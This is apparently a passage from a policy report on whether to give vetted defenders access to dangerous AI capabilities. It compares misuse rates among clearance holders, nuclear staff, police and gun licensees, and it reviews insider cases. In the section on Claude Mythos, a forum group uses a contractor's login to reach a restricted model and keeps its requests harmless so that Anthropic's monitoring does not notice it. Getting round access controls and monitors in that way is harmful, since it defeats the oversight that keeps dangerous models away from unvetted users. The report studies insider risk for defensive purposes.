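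A small panel of independent experts could check the claims without publishing the method. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members include academics and industry researchers, advises on how to disclose a break. Anthropic showed drafts of the lattice papers to outside cryptographers, and on the day the papers came out, the group published its view that they posed no short-term danger. The companies mention no such review in their December 5 statement. A panel would add a few people who know the method, and someone would have to choose them, so in practice withholding is a trusted access programme with a very short list.

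### What would settle the disagreement

Someone could hold different views for different capabilities, favouring open access to ordinary bug-finding, vetting for models that write working attacks, and secrecy for a method that breaks encryption currently in use. People disagree about which approach suits each capability, and the answers below would support one view or another.

| Disputed question | Vetted defenders first | Open access | Withholding |
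|---|---|---|---|
| How soon will attackers have the capability anyway? | Soon, but late enough for defenders to use a head start | They already have it, or will within weeks | Late enough for people to replace what it threatens |
| Who needs it in order to defend? | Mainly organisations that maintain important software | Many small defenders whom no programme would approve | Almost nobody, because a fix works without it |
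| How well can gatekeepers choose holders? | Well enough to keep betrayal rare | Badly, or in their own interest | Never well enough for harm this large |
| How much harm can one holder do before others stop it? | Less than the holders' access prevents | Little, because many defenders notice and repair it | An enormous amount, which nobody can undo |

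## How often vetted and licensed people go on to cause harm

Supporters of trusted access programmes expect betrayal to be rare among the people approved. These programmes are new and have little track record, but other fields have trusted people with dangerous things for decades. The US government clears some people to read its secrets and certifies others to handle nuclear weapons. Cities hire police officers, and states license people to carry handguns. The recorded rates of trouble in these groups range from less than one case per million people a year to about one in 25.

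Much of that gap comes from what each system counts. Expressing every rate as events per 100,000 person-years puts the groups on one scale.

### Espionage by people with security clearances

Of the 209 Americans in Herbig's espionage database, 138 held a clearance when their offences began, 62 did not, and the status of the other 9 is unknown. Of the 62, 21 relied on an accomplice who had access, and 16 passed only unclassified information. The count of cleared people who turned is therefore 138, and dividing all 209 by the number of clearance holders would give too high a rate. The 138 cases include leaks to the press and some export offences as well as spying for a foreign government, and some were failed attempts.

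The number of clearance holders is harder to establish. *Top Secret Government Bigger Than Ever*, from the conservative advocacy group Judicial Watch, quotes a report that no comprehensive count existed before 2010, when Congress began to require one. The quoted report also gives an official figure of 4.9 million clearances. The *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, lists 4,243,937 people as eligible for access to classified information on October 1, 2019, of whom 2,949,756 had access. The rest had passed their investigations and could receive access if their work required it. The smaller figure is the better one to use when calculating how often holders betray secrets, because people without access have little to betray.

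There is no official figure for most years from 1947 to 2015, so the calculation below assumes an average of 3 million holders, which is a guess based on the 2019 count.

1. Three million holders over 69 years make 207 million person-years.
2. Dividing 138 spies by 207 million gives 0.67 per million person-years, or about 0.07 per 100,000.
3. If the average was only 2 million holders, the rate rises to 1.0 per million. If it was 4.5 million, the rate falls to 0.44.

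At the middle rate, someone who held a clearance for twenty years would have about a 1 in 75,000 chance of appearing in Herbig's data as a spy.

The count should arguably be slightly higher. Twelve of the 62 people without clearances had held access earlier and either relied on their memories or kept documents to sell. They were trusted people who turned harmful, though only after their access ended. Adding them and the nine people of unknown status brings the total to 159, or 1.15 per million person-years using the low estimate of 2 million holders.

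These figures exclude spies whose cases never became public. Their number is impossible to know, according to Herbig and Wiskoff's (2002) earlier study using the same database, *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*. At least six Americans passed further screening and kept their clearances while spying.

If Herbig's data include half of all cleared spies, the middle estimate doubles to 1.3 per million. If they include only one in ten, it rises to 6.7 per million, which means nearly 1,400 cleared Americans spied or tried to during the period. Combining the one-in-ten fraction with the higher count and the lower number of clearance holders gives about 11.5 per million, or 1.2 per 100,000. The true fraction could be even smaller, but espionage is very rare even under this pessimistic estimate.

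The rate also changed over time:

| When they began | Cleared people who spied or tried to | Years | Rate per million person-years, assuming 3 million holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 51 | 33 | 0.5 |
| 1980–1989 | 50 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 1990–2015 | 37 | 26 | 0.5 |

The rate of publicly known spying by cleared Americans tripled in the 1980s and then fell. Some of the increase may have been real, but the government was also bringing more cases into the open. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute the rise partly to a change in prosecution policy in the 1970s and to new laws, including one on handling classified information in court. They also found that three-quarters of the spies whom investigators stopped before they passed anything came from the 1980s. The rate since 1990 may still rise as more cases from that period come to light.

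Cleared people were roughly 110 times as likely to spy as people without clearances, assuming the United States had an average of 150 million uncleared adults over the period. On that assumption, the 62 uncleared offenders amount to about 0.006 per million person-years. Cleared people have access to secrets they could sell, which most other people lack, so the difference isn't evidence that background investigations turn people into spies.

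### Removals from nuclear weapons work

The US military's Personnel Reliability Program certifies the people who work with nuclear weapons. It interviews them and examines their background, medical and personnel files, then keeps watching them for signs of unreliability. It can withdraw certification for drug or alcohol abuse, negligence, serious offences, erratic behaviour or a poor attitude.

*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) gives the programme's totals for each year from 1975 to 1990. The yearly headcounts add up to 1,646,310 person-years, during which the programme removed 66,133 people. That is 4.0% a year, or about 4,000 per 100,000 person-years. This rate is about 60,000 times the middle estimate for espionage.

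Nuclear weapons staff were removed because they might be unsafe near a weapon, so a removal is closer to a failed vetting check than to a betrayal. The removal rate therefore doesn't mean that they were 60,000 times less trustworthy than people with clearances. Abrams doesn't list misusing a weapon among the reasons for removal. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of removals, and unsuitable mental, physical or character traits for another 20%. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by Congress's audit office, notes that removal is not a punishment and may follow from poor physical health.

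The programme removed 10,660 people for courts martial, serious civil convictions or behaviour showing contempt for the law. That is about 650 per 100,000 person-years, a sixth of the total rate. This narrower category is a closer measure of misconduct than the total, but it still includes people whom no court had convicted.

The record is much better for deliberate misuse of a weapon, the outcome that the programme exists to prevent. Abrams wrote that safeguards had "worked thus far", and there was no unauthorised launch or detonation in those 1.65 million person-years. If the true rate had been 1.8 per million person-years, the chance of seeing none would have been only about one in twenty. This record is evidence about the whole system, not just vetting. Firing a land-based missile took four officers in two separate control centres, so one disloyal officer would have needed accomplices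 or a way around the controls.

The removal rate fell from 4.9% in 1983 to 2.9% in 1990. Abrams found no evidence that supervisors had become more lenient, and thinks the rate fell mainly because the introduction of drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy in 1981 reduced drug use. Stronger enforcement lowered the recorded rate here, whereas a greater willingness to prosecute spies seems to have raised the recorded rate of espionage.

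Supervisors also failed to identify some dangerous people. A Pentagon official told GAO that supervisors rarely learned of problems through reports from colleagues, and in two fatal cases colleagues had noticed alarming behaviour without reporting it. Abrams describes two certified submariners from the same base in Washington State who killed five people between them in 1989 and 1990. The base had 1,024 certified people, so two killers in about a year is a rate of nearly 200 per 100,000 person-years. Measured against the 76,588 people certified nationwide in 1989, the rate is 2.6. The national rate is a minimum because it leaves out any killings elsewhere, but the local rate is badly inflated because people chose to look at that base after the killings. It would be easy to overestimate the risk in the same way after a scandal at one AI company's client.

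The US select agent programme, which controls work with dangerous pathogens such as the anthrax bacterium, raises a similar problem of definition. The FBI checks each person before they get access. The number of people it turns down would show how many the check catches, but not how many approved people later cause harm. Calculating a rate of harm would require the number of people removed for misconduct after approval, excluding those who changed jobs, and the number who held approval each year. Without those figures, the programme can't be compared with the others.

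### Crimes by police officers and licensed gun carriers

Data on police officers and licensed gun carriers come closer to counting actual wrongdoing, because the police and courts record it even when it is unrelated to the job or the licence.

*Police Integrity Lost* (Stinson, Liederbach and colleagues, 2016) covers arrests of state and local police officers across the United States from 2005 to 2011. It lists 6,724 cases involving 5,545 officers from 2,529 agencies, and gives a rate of 0.72 officers arrested per 1,000 a year. Dividing the cases by the roughly 750,000 such officers and by seven years gives a higher rate, about 1.3 per 1,000. Counting each arrested officer once gives 1.1. These differences are too small to matter in a comparison that covers several orders of magnitude. All three rates are about one per 1,000 officers a year, or 72 to 128 per 100,000 person-years.

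The count omits any arrest that the press did not report, because Stinson found the cases through Google News searches. It also omits officers whose colleagues ignored their crimes instead of arresting them. But it counts arrests rather than convictions, so some of these officers may have been innocent.

The same study also reports that 1.7 officers were arrested per 100,000 residents. Some people have misread this as a rate per 100,000 officers and compared it with the general public's arrest rate, about 3,888 per 100,000, which makes the police look more than 2,000 times as law-abiding as everyone else. The arrest rate per 100,000 officers is actually 30 to 54 times lower than the public's. The true gap is probably smaller, since the public's rate comes from police records and the officers' rate from news stories.

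Texas provides the best comparison between vetted and unvetted people. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Conviction Rates for Handgun License Holders* (2025) covers violent and sexual offences, robbery, weapons offences and a few related crimes. In 2024, Texas courts convicted people aged 21 or over of these offences 43,162 times. In 309 of those cases (0.72%), the person held a handgun licence at the time of the crime.

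That percentage means little without the number of licence holders. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Active License/Certified Instructor Counts* lists 1,700,877 licence holders at the end of 2021. If the number was similar in 2024, the rate was 18 convictions per 100,000 licence holders per year.

Calculating the conviction rate for Texans without a licence requires the number of Texans aged 21 or over. *Texas Milestone* (2016), in the National Rifle Association magazine America's 1st Freedom, reported just over a million licences, or about 5,600 per 100,000 people in that age group, which implies about 18 million people. Texas has grown since, so 22 million may be closer for 2024. Using these two population figures, the rate is 210 to 265 convictions per 100,000 person-years, 12 to 14 times the rate for licence holders.

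The background check probably explains only part of that difference. Minnesota sheriffs denied 597 of the 75,782 permit applications they received in 2025, or 0.8%, according to *2025 Annual report on Minnesota permit to carry holders released*, from the conservative think tank American Experiment. If Texas refuses a similar share, the refused applicants would need about one conviction for every four people each year to account for the entire gap, which is hard to believe. More of the difference must come from who applies. People with a serious criminal record may not apply because they know they would fail, which is a benefit of the check. Applicants may also be older or more settled than the average Texan, which has nothing to do with the check.

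The size of the gap between licence holders and other Texans also depends on the crime. Licence holders made up about 8% to 9% of Texans aged 21 or over. If they had been convicted at the same rate as everyone else, they would have had around 200 of the 2,411 convictions for robbery and aggravated robbery, but they had none. The gap was smaller for four serious sexual offences against children, where licence holders had 81 of the 2,692 convictions, about a third of other Texans' rate.

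This may be because criminal record checks work best against people the police already know about. Robbers often have a record, while someone who abuses a child in private may go years without one. A skilled security professional who misuses an AI model would probably also have a clean record. If so, the robbery figures are a poor guide to how much vetting would help, and the much smaller advantage for hidden crimes may be a better one.

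### Why the rates are so far apart

| Group and period | Holders at a time | What counted, and how often | Rate per 100,000 person-years | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US clearance holders, 1947–2015 (Herbig; ODNI) | 3 million assumed | 138 people who spied, leaked or tried to | 0.07; up to 1.2 with pessimistic assumptions | Secret cases and undiscovered spies |
| Texas handgun licence holders, 2024 (Texas Department of Public Safety) | 1.7 million, from 2021 | 309 convictions for listed offences | 18 | Crimes that nobody reported or solved |
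| US state and local police, 2005–2011 (Stinson and colleagues) | About 750,000 | 6,724 arrest cases | 72–128 | Arrests without press coverage, crimes without an arrest |
| Other Texans aged 21 or over, 2024 (not vetted) | About 16–20 million | 42,853 convictions for the same listed offences | 210–265 | Crimes that nobody reported or solved |
| US nuclear weapons staff, 1975–1990 (Abrams) | 66,510–119,625 | 10,660 removals for serious offences or contempt for the law | 650 | Offences that supervisors never learned of |
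| Minnesota gun permit holders, 2025 (American Experiment) | About 375,000 | 5,647 people convicted of any crime | 1,500 | Crimes that nobody reported or solved |
| US nuclear weapons staff, 1975–1990 (Abrams) | 66,510–119,625 | 66,133 removals for any reason | 4,000 | Warning signs that colleagues kept to themselves |

The definition of harm affects the rate most. Minnesota's permit holders appear about 80 times as dangerous as Texas's, although both groups passed a check to carry a gun. American Experiment's Minnesota figure includes every crime down to misdemeanours, while the Texas report mainly covers violence, sexual offences, robbery and weapons offences. Within the nuclear programme, the rate for the same people in the same years can be 4,000, 650 or close to zero, depending on whether harm means unreliability, serious misconduct or misuse of a weapon. Anyone who quotes a rate without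 defining harm could therefore be off by a factor of thousands.

Rates of harm also depend on opportunity. Almost anyone can assault a neighbour, with or without a licence, but a spy usually needs secrets and someone who wants them. That keeps espionage rare even among people with clearances, and far rarer among everyone else. Crimes that need an unusual capability and a willing buyer tend to have low rates for reasons that have little to do with how honest the vetted people are.

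Differences in detection can't explain most of the gap between the espionage rate among cleared Americans and the police rates. For the espionage rate to match the lowest police figure, Herbig's data would have to include only about one in 1,100 cleared spies, meaning that almost 150,000 cleared Americans had spied or tried to since 1947. Undercounting on that scale is hard to believe. But poor detection could easily hide a twofold or tenfold difference, so the ranking of groups with similar rates, such as police officers and Texas licence holders, is much less certain.

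The effect of stricter selection is the hardest to isolate. Nuclear weapons staff were checked much more closely than gun carriers, yet they have the highest rate in the table because the programme kept applying a strict standard after certifying them. Strict checks should reduce later harm, but they also lead to more removals. Knowing how many people each system turns away would help, but the share of intelligence agencies' clearance decisions that ended in denial or revocation is redacted in the released copy of ODNI's report. Written standards can also be stricter than actual practice. At one nuclear site, GAO examined 54 personnel records and found six people with past drug use whom officials had certified anyway, without documenting why.

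All these rates cover only what holders do themselves. The Texas count, for example, leaves out crimes that thieves commit with guns stolen from licence holders. Harm from compromised access therefore needs a separate rate.

### Which group is most like verified AI users

No group in the table fully matches an independent security researcher who joins a trusted access programme. Such a researcher applies voluntarily, passes a check of identity and purpose, and then uses the capability for ordinary work, often alone and several times a week.

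Clearance holders are the natural comparison group for engineers at a company like Apple or Microsoft. Both groups work for an established organisation that can fire them, and the harm in both cases is betraying a specific trust. But the rate at which clearance holders cause harm is probably too low an estimate for AI users in general. Classic espionage involves passing information to a foreign government, while someone who uses an AI model to break into a bank can make money without dealing with anyone else. A clearance also involves a deeper investigation than an identity check.

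Texas licence holders resemble verified users more closely in how the state selects them. They are private citizens who ask for permission, pass a record check and then receive little supervision. But most of their crimes don't depend on the licence. For example, someone could assault a relative at home without a permit to carry a gun in public. The Texas rate therefore mostly measures how often adults with fairly clean records commit serious crimes of any kind.

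Police officers are probably the best single comparison for individual defenders. They pass checks before receiving powers that ordinary people lack, and they receive those powers to protect others. They use them at work every day, so they have frequent chances to abuse them. Doctors and financial advisers also hold their clients' trust, but they don't usually learn criminal techniques in order to stop criminals.

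The comparison is still weak in several ways. Many arrests of officers may have nothing to do with police powers, so the rate probably overstates how often officers abuse their position. Victims of police misconduct have often seen the officer's face or badge, while someone whose files an intruder copied may never find out. An AI company can log every request a user makes, whereas a police department can't record everything an officer does. But those logs won't always show whether the user had permission to attack a system. An independent researcher may also lack the supervisors and partners that officers have.

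Data on police officers and Texas licence holders give a rough range of 18 to 128 detected serious offences per 100,000 person-years. In a programme with 10,000 verified individuals, that would mean about two to thirteen cases a year. The middle espionage rate would mean one case every 150 years, or one every 15 years even if only one spy in ten ever became known.

The choice of comparison can therefore decide whether access looks worthwhile. In the earlier invented example, where a betrayal did a thousand times as much harm as a year of access prevented, the limit was 100 harmful holders per 100,000 each year. Texas licence holders fall well below that limit, and the police estimates fall on both sides of it. With the more harmful betrayal in that example, the limit drops to 10 per 100,000, and only clearance holders remain below it. People who favour access and people who oppose it can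 each find a rate in the table to support their view. The espionage rate would be the hardest to defend as a comparison for individuals who have passed little more than an identity check.

Rates for individuals also don't apply to organisations. If a thousand employees of one approved company can use a model, then at the police rates, the chance that at least one of them would commit a detected offence in a given year is about 51% to 72%, assuming their risks are independent. A programme that counts the company as one holder would record a much higher rate of harm, although its employees were no more likely to offend than anyone else's.

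### What AI companies would need to publish

The best evidence would come from the AI programmes themselves. OpenAI's announcement of Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing describe who can join and what the models have found, but neither gives a misuse rate for verified users. It is unclear whether any AI company has published one elsewhere.

The number of accounts a company closed would be of limited use on its own, because the company might close an account when a user broke a minor rule, failed to renew a document or made a request that looked suspicious. If it closed 4% of verified accounts in a year, that would match the removal rate in the nuclear programme, but readers could infer little about deliberate harm from either rate. For the figure to be useful, the company would need to separate confirmed attacks from suspected ones, and misuse by verified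 users from misuse by people who stole their accounts. If it also reported the number of users, how long each had access and how it looked for misuse, outsiders could estimate how much it might have missed.

Even a record with no known misuse would take time to become informative. Suppose 10,000 verified users had access for a year and the company would have noticed any serious misuse. If it found none, it could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 30 per 100,000 person-years, which would rule out the police rates but not the Texas rate. If it would have noticed only half of such cases, that upper limit would double to 60. The company would need about 4.5 million person-years without a case to show that verified users were as trustworthy as clearance holders appear to be.

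Harm may also be unusually rare in a programme's first year. Herbig and Wiskoff found that very few people apply for access to secrets already intending to spy, and just over half of the offenders in Herbig's most recent group were 40 or older when they began spying. If AI users turn harmful in a similar way, most of the harm in a programme that has just admitted thousands of people will come later.

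## Security insiders who became attackers, and outsiders who used insiders' access

Individual cases are more useful than rates of harm for explaining how a vetted person turns harmful and why it can take years for anyone to notice. Several good ones come from cybersecurity, where the work is closest to that of people in trusted access programmes, and one comes from biodefence, where one person with access can kill. These cases are well documented because something went badly wrong, so they aren't evidence of how often harm happens.

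### Incident responders who joined a ransomware gang

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and the attackers often threaten to publish stolen data as well. In the BlackCat gang, also called ALPHV, developers maintained the software and a website for extorting victims, while "affiliates" broke into companies and shared the ransom with the developers. Attacked companies often hire incident responders to help them recover, and some hire a negotiator to bargain with the attackers.

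Angelo Martino was a ransomware negotiator at DigitalMint, a US company. According to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, BlackCat attackers began paying him in April 2023 for information about his clients' negotiating strategy. He also told them his clients' insurance limits, as CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* reports, so they knew how much a client could afford.

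The negotiator argued for a lower price in the official chat, which his employer and clients could read, while telling the attackers in a private channel to refuse. For one client, a hospitality company, he offered $1 million, calling it "a very serious offer". The attackers replied, as he had instructed, that they knew about the company's insurance. The company eventually paid almost $16.5 million.

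Five clients paid a combined $75.3 million between April and September 2023, including nearly $26.8 million from a nonprofit. Martino didn't cause all of that loss, because the clients had already been attacked when they hired DigitalMint. Some would probably have paid a ransom even with an honest negotiator, though nobody can know how much less the total would have been.

Martino also attacked other companies directly. His partners were Kevin Martin, who joined DigitalMint as a negotiator after the conspiracy began, and Ryan Goldberg, who managed incident response at another security firm, Sygnia. Martino obtained a BlackCat affiliate account and shared it with them. The three agreed to give the gang's administrators 20% of any ransom, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. They attacked five companies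 and received one payment, about $1.2 million in Bitcoin from a medical company. They also caused a leak of patient data from a doctor's office.

Martino's clients paid about sixty times as much as the companies that the three men attacked themselves. The size of the victims may explain part of this gap, but Martino's job also gave him information that hacking skill alone could not, because clients who thought he was on their side told him what they could afford.

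Martino had worked in cybersecurity since at least 2015, including at the government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. According to court records cited by CyberScoop, he was already committing crimes when DigitalMint hired him in 2022, although prosecutors date this conspiracy from April 2023. DigitalMint told CyberScoop that its controls, including background checks, met industry standards. If the court records are right, Martino had turned harmful before he joined the company, and its background check missed this, perhaps because he had no convictions.

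DigitalMint dismissed Martino and cut off his access in April 2025, when federal investigators told the company about him. That was two years after he began selling clients' secrets and about nineteen months after the last of the five clients paid. A judge later sentenced Martino to 70 months in prison, and Goldberg and Martin to four years each. Goldberg had fled abroad to avoid prosecution, and the FBI tracked him through ten countries.

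### An executive who sold exploits to Russia

Peter Williams sold exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws. Many exploits target "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. Williams worked for Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits and sells only to the US government and its allies.

Williams had probably passed much deeper checks than Martino. He worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). Uren expects that L3Harris, as a defence contractor, already had fairly strict security procedures.

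Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the internet. This protects against hackers, but Williams had permission to use the network. Without triggering a security alert, he copied code onto a portable hard drive in Washington and Sydney, moved it to his own computer and removed anything that identified him or the company.

Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that Williams contacted Operation Zero, a Russian broker that buys and resells exploits, in April 2022 under the name "John Taylor". He sold the broker a first exploit under a contract worth about $240,000. Later contracts covered other tools, and some included extra payments if he kept the code working after software updates.

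In October 2024, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams became general manager that month, and the company had him oversee the person who ran the internal inquiry. The inquiry concluded that nobody had broken into the secure network, although a former employee had improperly used an air-gapped device to go online.

Four months later, during a video call, Williams suspended another employee, whom the company then fired. A colleague later told the man that Trenchant suspected him of leaking exploits for Google's Chrome browser. He called himself a scapegoat and said he worked on iPhone software and had no access to the Chrome exploits. It is unclear whether Williams deliberately framed him, or whether the tools Williams sold included any for Chrome.

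Williams kept selling during the investigation. In June 2025, he agreed to supply another tool for $500,000, and days later he met with the FBI about the theft. In a July interview, he told agents that someone with access had probably copied the code onto an external device, which was how he had stolen it. In August, agents confronted him with evidence and he confessed, more than three years after his first sale.

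Williams admitted stealing eight exploit components and causing his employer a $35 million loss, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He also acknowledged harming American and Australian intelligence agencies. The loss figure is uncertain because Zero Day could not establish where prosecutors got it, though Williams had given the FBI a similar estimate for just two of the tools. His contracts were for more than $4 million, and he received at least $1.3 million.

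If the loss estimate is even roughly right, the losses Williams caused far exceeded what he was paid. The amount an insider accepts is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they can do. Williams also lost control of what he sold. After discovering that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, he sold at least one more tool. US officials later found that Operation Zero had resold some of the tools to at least one other unauthorised user.

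Uren considers the leak almost as serious as one from inside an allied intelligence agency, but he does not want governments to abandon private exploit companies. Many agencies need such tools and are too small to build their own. He expects governments to demand stronger personnel security instead. The argument for giving vetted defenders powerful AI is similar, because in both cases one betrayal does not remove the original need for access.

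### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to US senators and news organisations. Five people died and 17 others became ill. About ten thousand people took antibiotics because they might have been exposed, and a contaminated mail centre in New Jersey stayed closed until 2005.

The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters alone. Ivins was a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where he had spent more than twenty years working on anthrax vaccines. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence against him.

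Investigators started with the spores, which belonged to the Ames strain, held by laboratories around the world. When scientists grew the spores, some colonies looked unusual because of mutations. The FBI developed genetic tests for four of these variants and ran them on samples collected from the laboratories. By 2007, it had concluded that the spores in the letters descended from RMR-1029, a batch Ivins had created and kept in a flask. It then investigated everyone with access to that batch and ruled out all but him.

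Other evidence also pointed to Ivins. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which was unusual for him, and he couldn't explain why. He feared that the Army would end his vaccine programme, which revived after the attacks. The letters came from a postbox outside a building used by a sorority he admitted being obsessed with.

In 2011, the National Research Council, which reviewed the laboratory work at the FBI's request, found the link to the flask "not as conclusive as stated". The genetic results were consistent with the spores coming from RMR-1029 but did not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. Even if the spores descended from that batch, someone must have grown more of them at least once before mailing them. The reviewers also couldn't determine how much skill the sender needed, and their estimates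 of the time required ranged from two or three days to several months.

Those doubts also affect the detective work, because ruling out everyone else with access to the flask proves much less if the spores came from somewhere else. The reviewers did not assess that work and took no position on Ivins's guilt. The other evidence still makes him a strong suspect, but the case against him is weaker than the official conclusion suggests.

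#### What the checks missed

A court-appointed panel of psychiatrists and other experts later examined Ivins's medical records, some of which dated from before the laboratory hired him in 1980. The panel found that he had left his psychiatric history off annual medical forms. On other disclosure forms, he had named a psychiatrist and signed waivers allowing background investigators to interview her and read her records, but they did neither, according to CBS News' *Panel*. The panel concluded that his history would have disqualified him from holding a clearance and having access to anthrax.

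Some warning signs were harder to find. Culp (2013) notes in *Lessons not learned* that Ivins committed several burglaries over the two decades before the letters, was not caught, and told only his psychiatrists about them. A check for convictions would have found nothing. Colleagues knew him as a harmless eccentric who juggled at children's parties. In the last months of his career, many saw his condition getting worse but did not report it.

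The panel believed that someone could have foreseen and prevented the attacks. But it assumed Ivins was guilty and had the benefit of hindsight, and its chairman had advised the FBI during the investigation. The panel did not claim that psychiatric records can identify future attackers in general. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of its members believed that a "bioterrorist profile" exists. But if the panel was right about the clearance rules, the failure to follow up was serious whether or not Ivins sent the letters.

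The Army also granted him a security clearance in 2004, three years after the attacks, and did not end his access to the Ames strain until November 2007, when the FBI searched his house. If the FBI's conclusion is correct, the attacker could still work with anthrax for six years after the letters.

### A contractor's login and Claude Mythos

A small group on a private online forum reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The group collected information about unreleased AI models, and one member worked for a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, the group used this person's login and guessed the model's web address with the help of details from a data breach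 at Mercor, an AI training start-up.

Anthropic's choice of partners didn't prevent this, because the group got in through a supplier. The contractor's employee may have passed checks, but nobody had approved the other members of the forum. The employee may not have been approved for Mythos either, since the group had to guess where to find it. If the employee knowingly shared the login, the incident also involved a breach of trust by an insider, which makes it hard to separate compromised access from betrayal.

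The group had used Mythos regularly for about two weeks when Bloomberg reported the activity on April 21, and it reportedly still had access then. Members showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. Bloomberg's source also claimed the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

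There is no evidence that the group attacked anyone. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group's members avoided cybersecurity tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them, and used the model for harmless work. Monitoring only for dangerous requests would miss them. Anthropic would also have to check whether the right person was using each login, and for the right model.

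David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, argues in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of employees at the approved companies probably had access. He also believes that China must already have reached the model if a random online forum could. That doesn't follow, because the forum had an insider's login and useful information from a data breach. But the possibility is difficult to rule out, since a careful spy would not show a journalist that they had access.

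### A clearance lent to North Korean job seekers

North Korea earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year by placing workers in remote technology jobs at foreign companies under false identities. John Allen Kurrle Jr., an employee of a US defence contractor, aided this scheme by lending his name and top secret clearance. Kapko (2026), in *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*, reports that people using his identity applied for at least 88 jobs and received nine offers between June and October 2025.

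One job offer came from a California company that needed a software engineer for a generative AI project for part of the US military. The company sent a laptop to Kurrle's home in Virginia, where he kept such laptops running so that people abroad could control them. The new engineer therefore appeared to the company to be working in the United States.

The company held a video call to confirm that its new employee was eligible to work and noticed that the man on the screen did not match Kurrle's age or appearance. It dismissed him before he did any work on the military contract. By then, it had paid him almost $2,200 for 32 hours of training. The longest job anyone held in Kurrle's name lasted about three weeks and paid $4,800.

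The government had investigated Kurrle before trusting him with secrets, but employers could learn nothing from that investigation about the stranger using his name. Kurrle betrayed the people who cleared him, and the companies that hired him faced compromised access. He pleaded guilty in October 2026 and is due to be sentenced in January 2027. He maintains that he didn't know North Korea was involved.

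In a separate scheme, an overseas worker using a borrowed identity got further, accessing export-controlled data at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, according to the Justice Department. More thorough screening by employers doesn't always prevent this, because the people who lend their identities can help the workers pass it, as three Americans did, according to SecurityWeek.

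### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, the organisation that had granted access learned of the problem from someone else.

| Case | When the misuse began | When the organisation found out | How it found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martino | April 2023 | April 2025 | Federal investigators told his employer |
| Williams | April 2022 | The leak in October 2024, the culprit in August 2025 | Someone, probably the FBI, told Trenchant about the leak; the FBI later identified him |
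| Ivins, if he was guilty | September 2001 | By November 2007 | The FBI traced the spores and searched his house |
| Mythos group | April 7, 2026 | By April 21, 2026 | The group's activity reached Bloomberg |
| Worker using Kurrle's identity at the California company | 2025 | Within 32 paid hours | The company checked his face on a video call |

One reason is that insiders can learn how an organisation looks for wrongdoing, and sometimes take part in the search. Williams oversaw the inquiry into his own thefts. Ivins, as an anthrax expert, supplied the FBI with samples from his own flask. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. Bunn and Sagan, who describe Hanssen's case in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), recommend especially close monitoring of people who know an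 organisation's defences in detail.

Looking harder for malicious insiders can also harm innocent people while the real offender keeps working. In 2002, the public learned that the FBI was interested in Steven Hatfill, who had worked at Ivins's laboratory with the same strain of anthrax. Investigators later excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms where the laboratory kept RMR-1029. The Trenchant employee whom Williams suspended may have been another innocent suspect.

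A two-person rule for sensitive work would have helped in some cases more than others. A second person in the laboratory at night would have made it harder for Ivins to prepare spores unnoticed, and Culp quotes a microbiologist who wanted such a rule for the most dangerous pathogens. Requiring a second approval to copy code might have stopped Williams. The rule would probably have helped less with Martino, because DigitalMint could already read his official negotiations, and they looked normal because the betrayal took place elsewhere. An AI company that logs every request faces the same difficulty if a user takes the model's answer and misuses it on another computer.

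Better background checks would have helped mainly with Ivins, whose records were available. Nothing in the public accounts suggests a check would have caught Williams before his first sale. Bunn and Sagan note that many insiders who stole from guarded facilities showed no sign of being untrustworthy until long after they were hired. In the Mythos and Kurrle cases, the pressing question was who was using the access, and one video call was enough to find out.

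These similarities are less reliable than they look. Cases that employers catch early and handle quietly rarely become public, so the famous cases would tend to be ones that lasted for years and were exposed by outsiders, even if most employers caught most offenders early. Two major cybersecurity prosecutions close together could mean that more insiders are turning harmful, or that the FBI is looking harder. Bunn and Sagan describe serious insider problems as relatively rare.

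The offenders' backgrounds are similarly limited as evidence. Martino and Williams both had long careers in security and jobs that let them do sensitive work unobserved, but the same is true of thousands of people who never betray anyone. Without comparing the two groups, nobody can tell which details of the offenders' backgrounds were warning signs.

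## What predicts that a trusted person will cause harm

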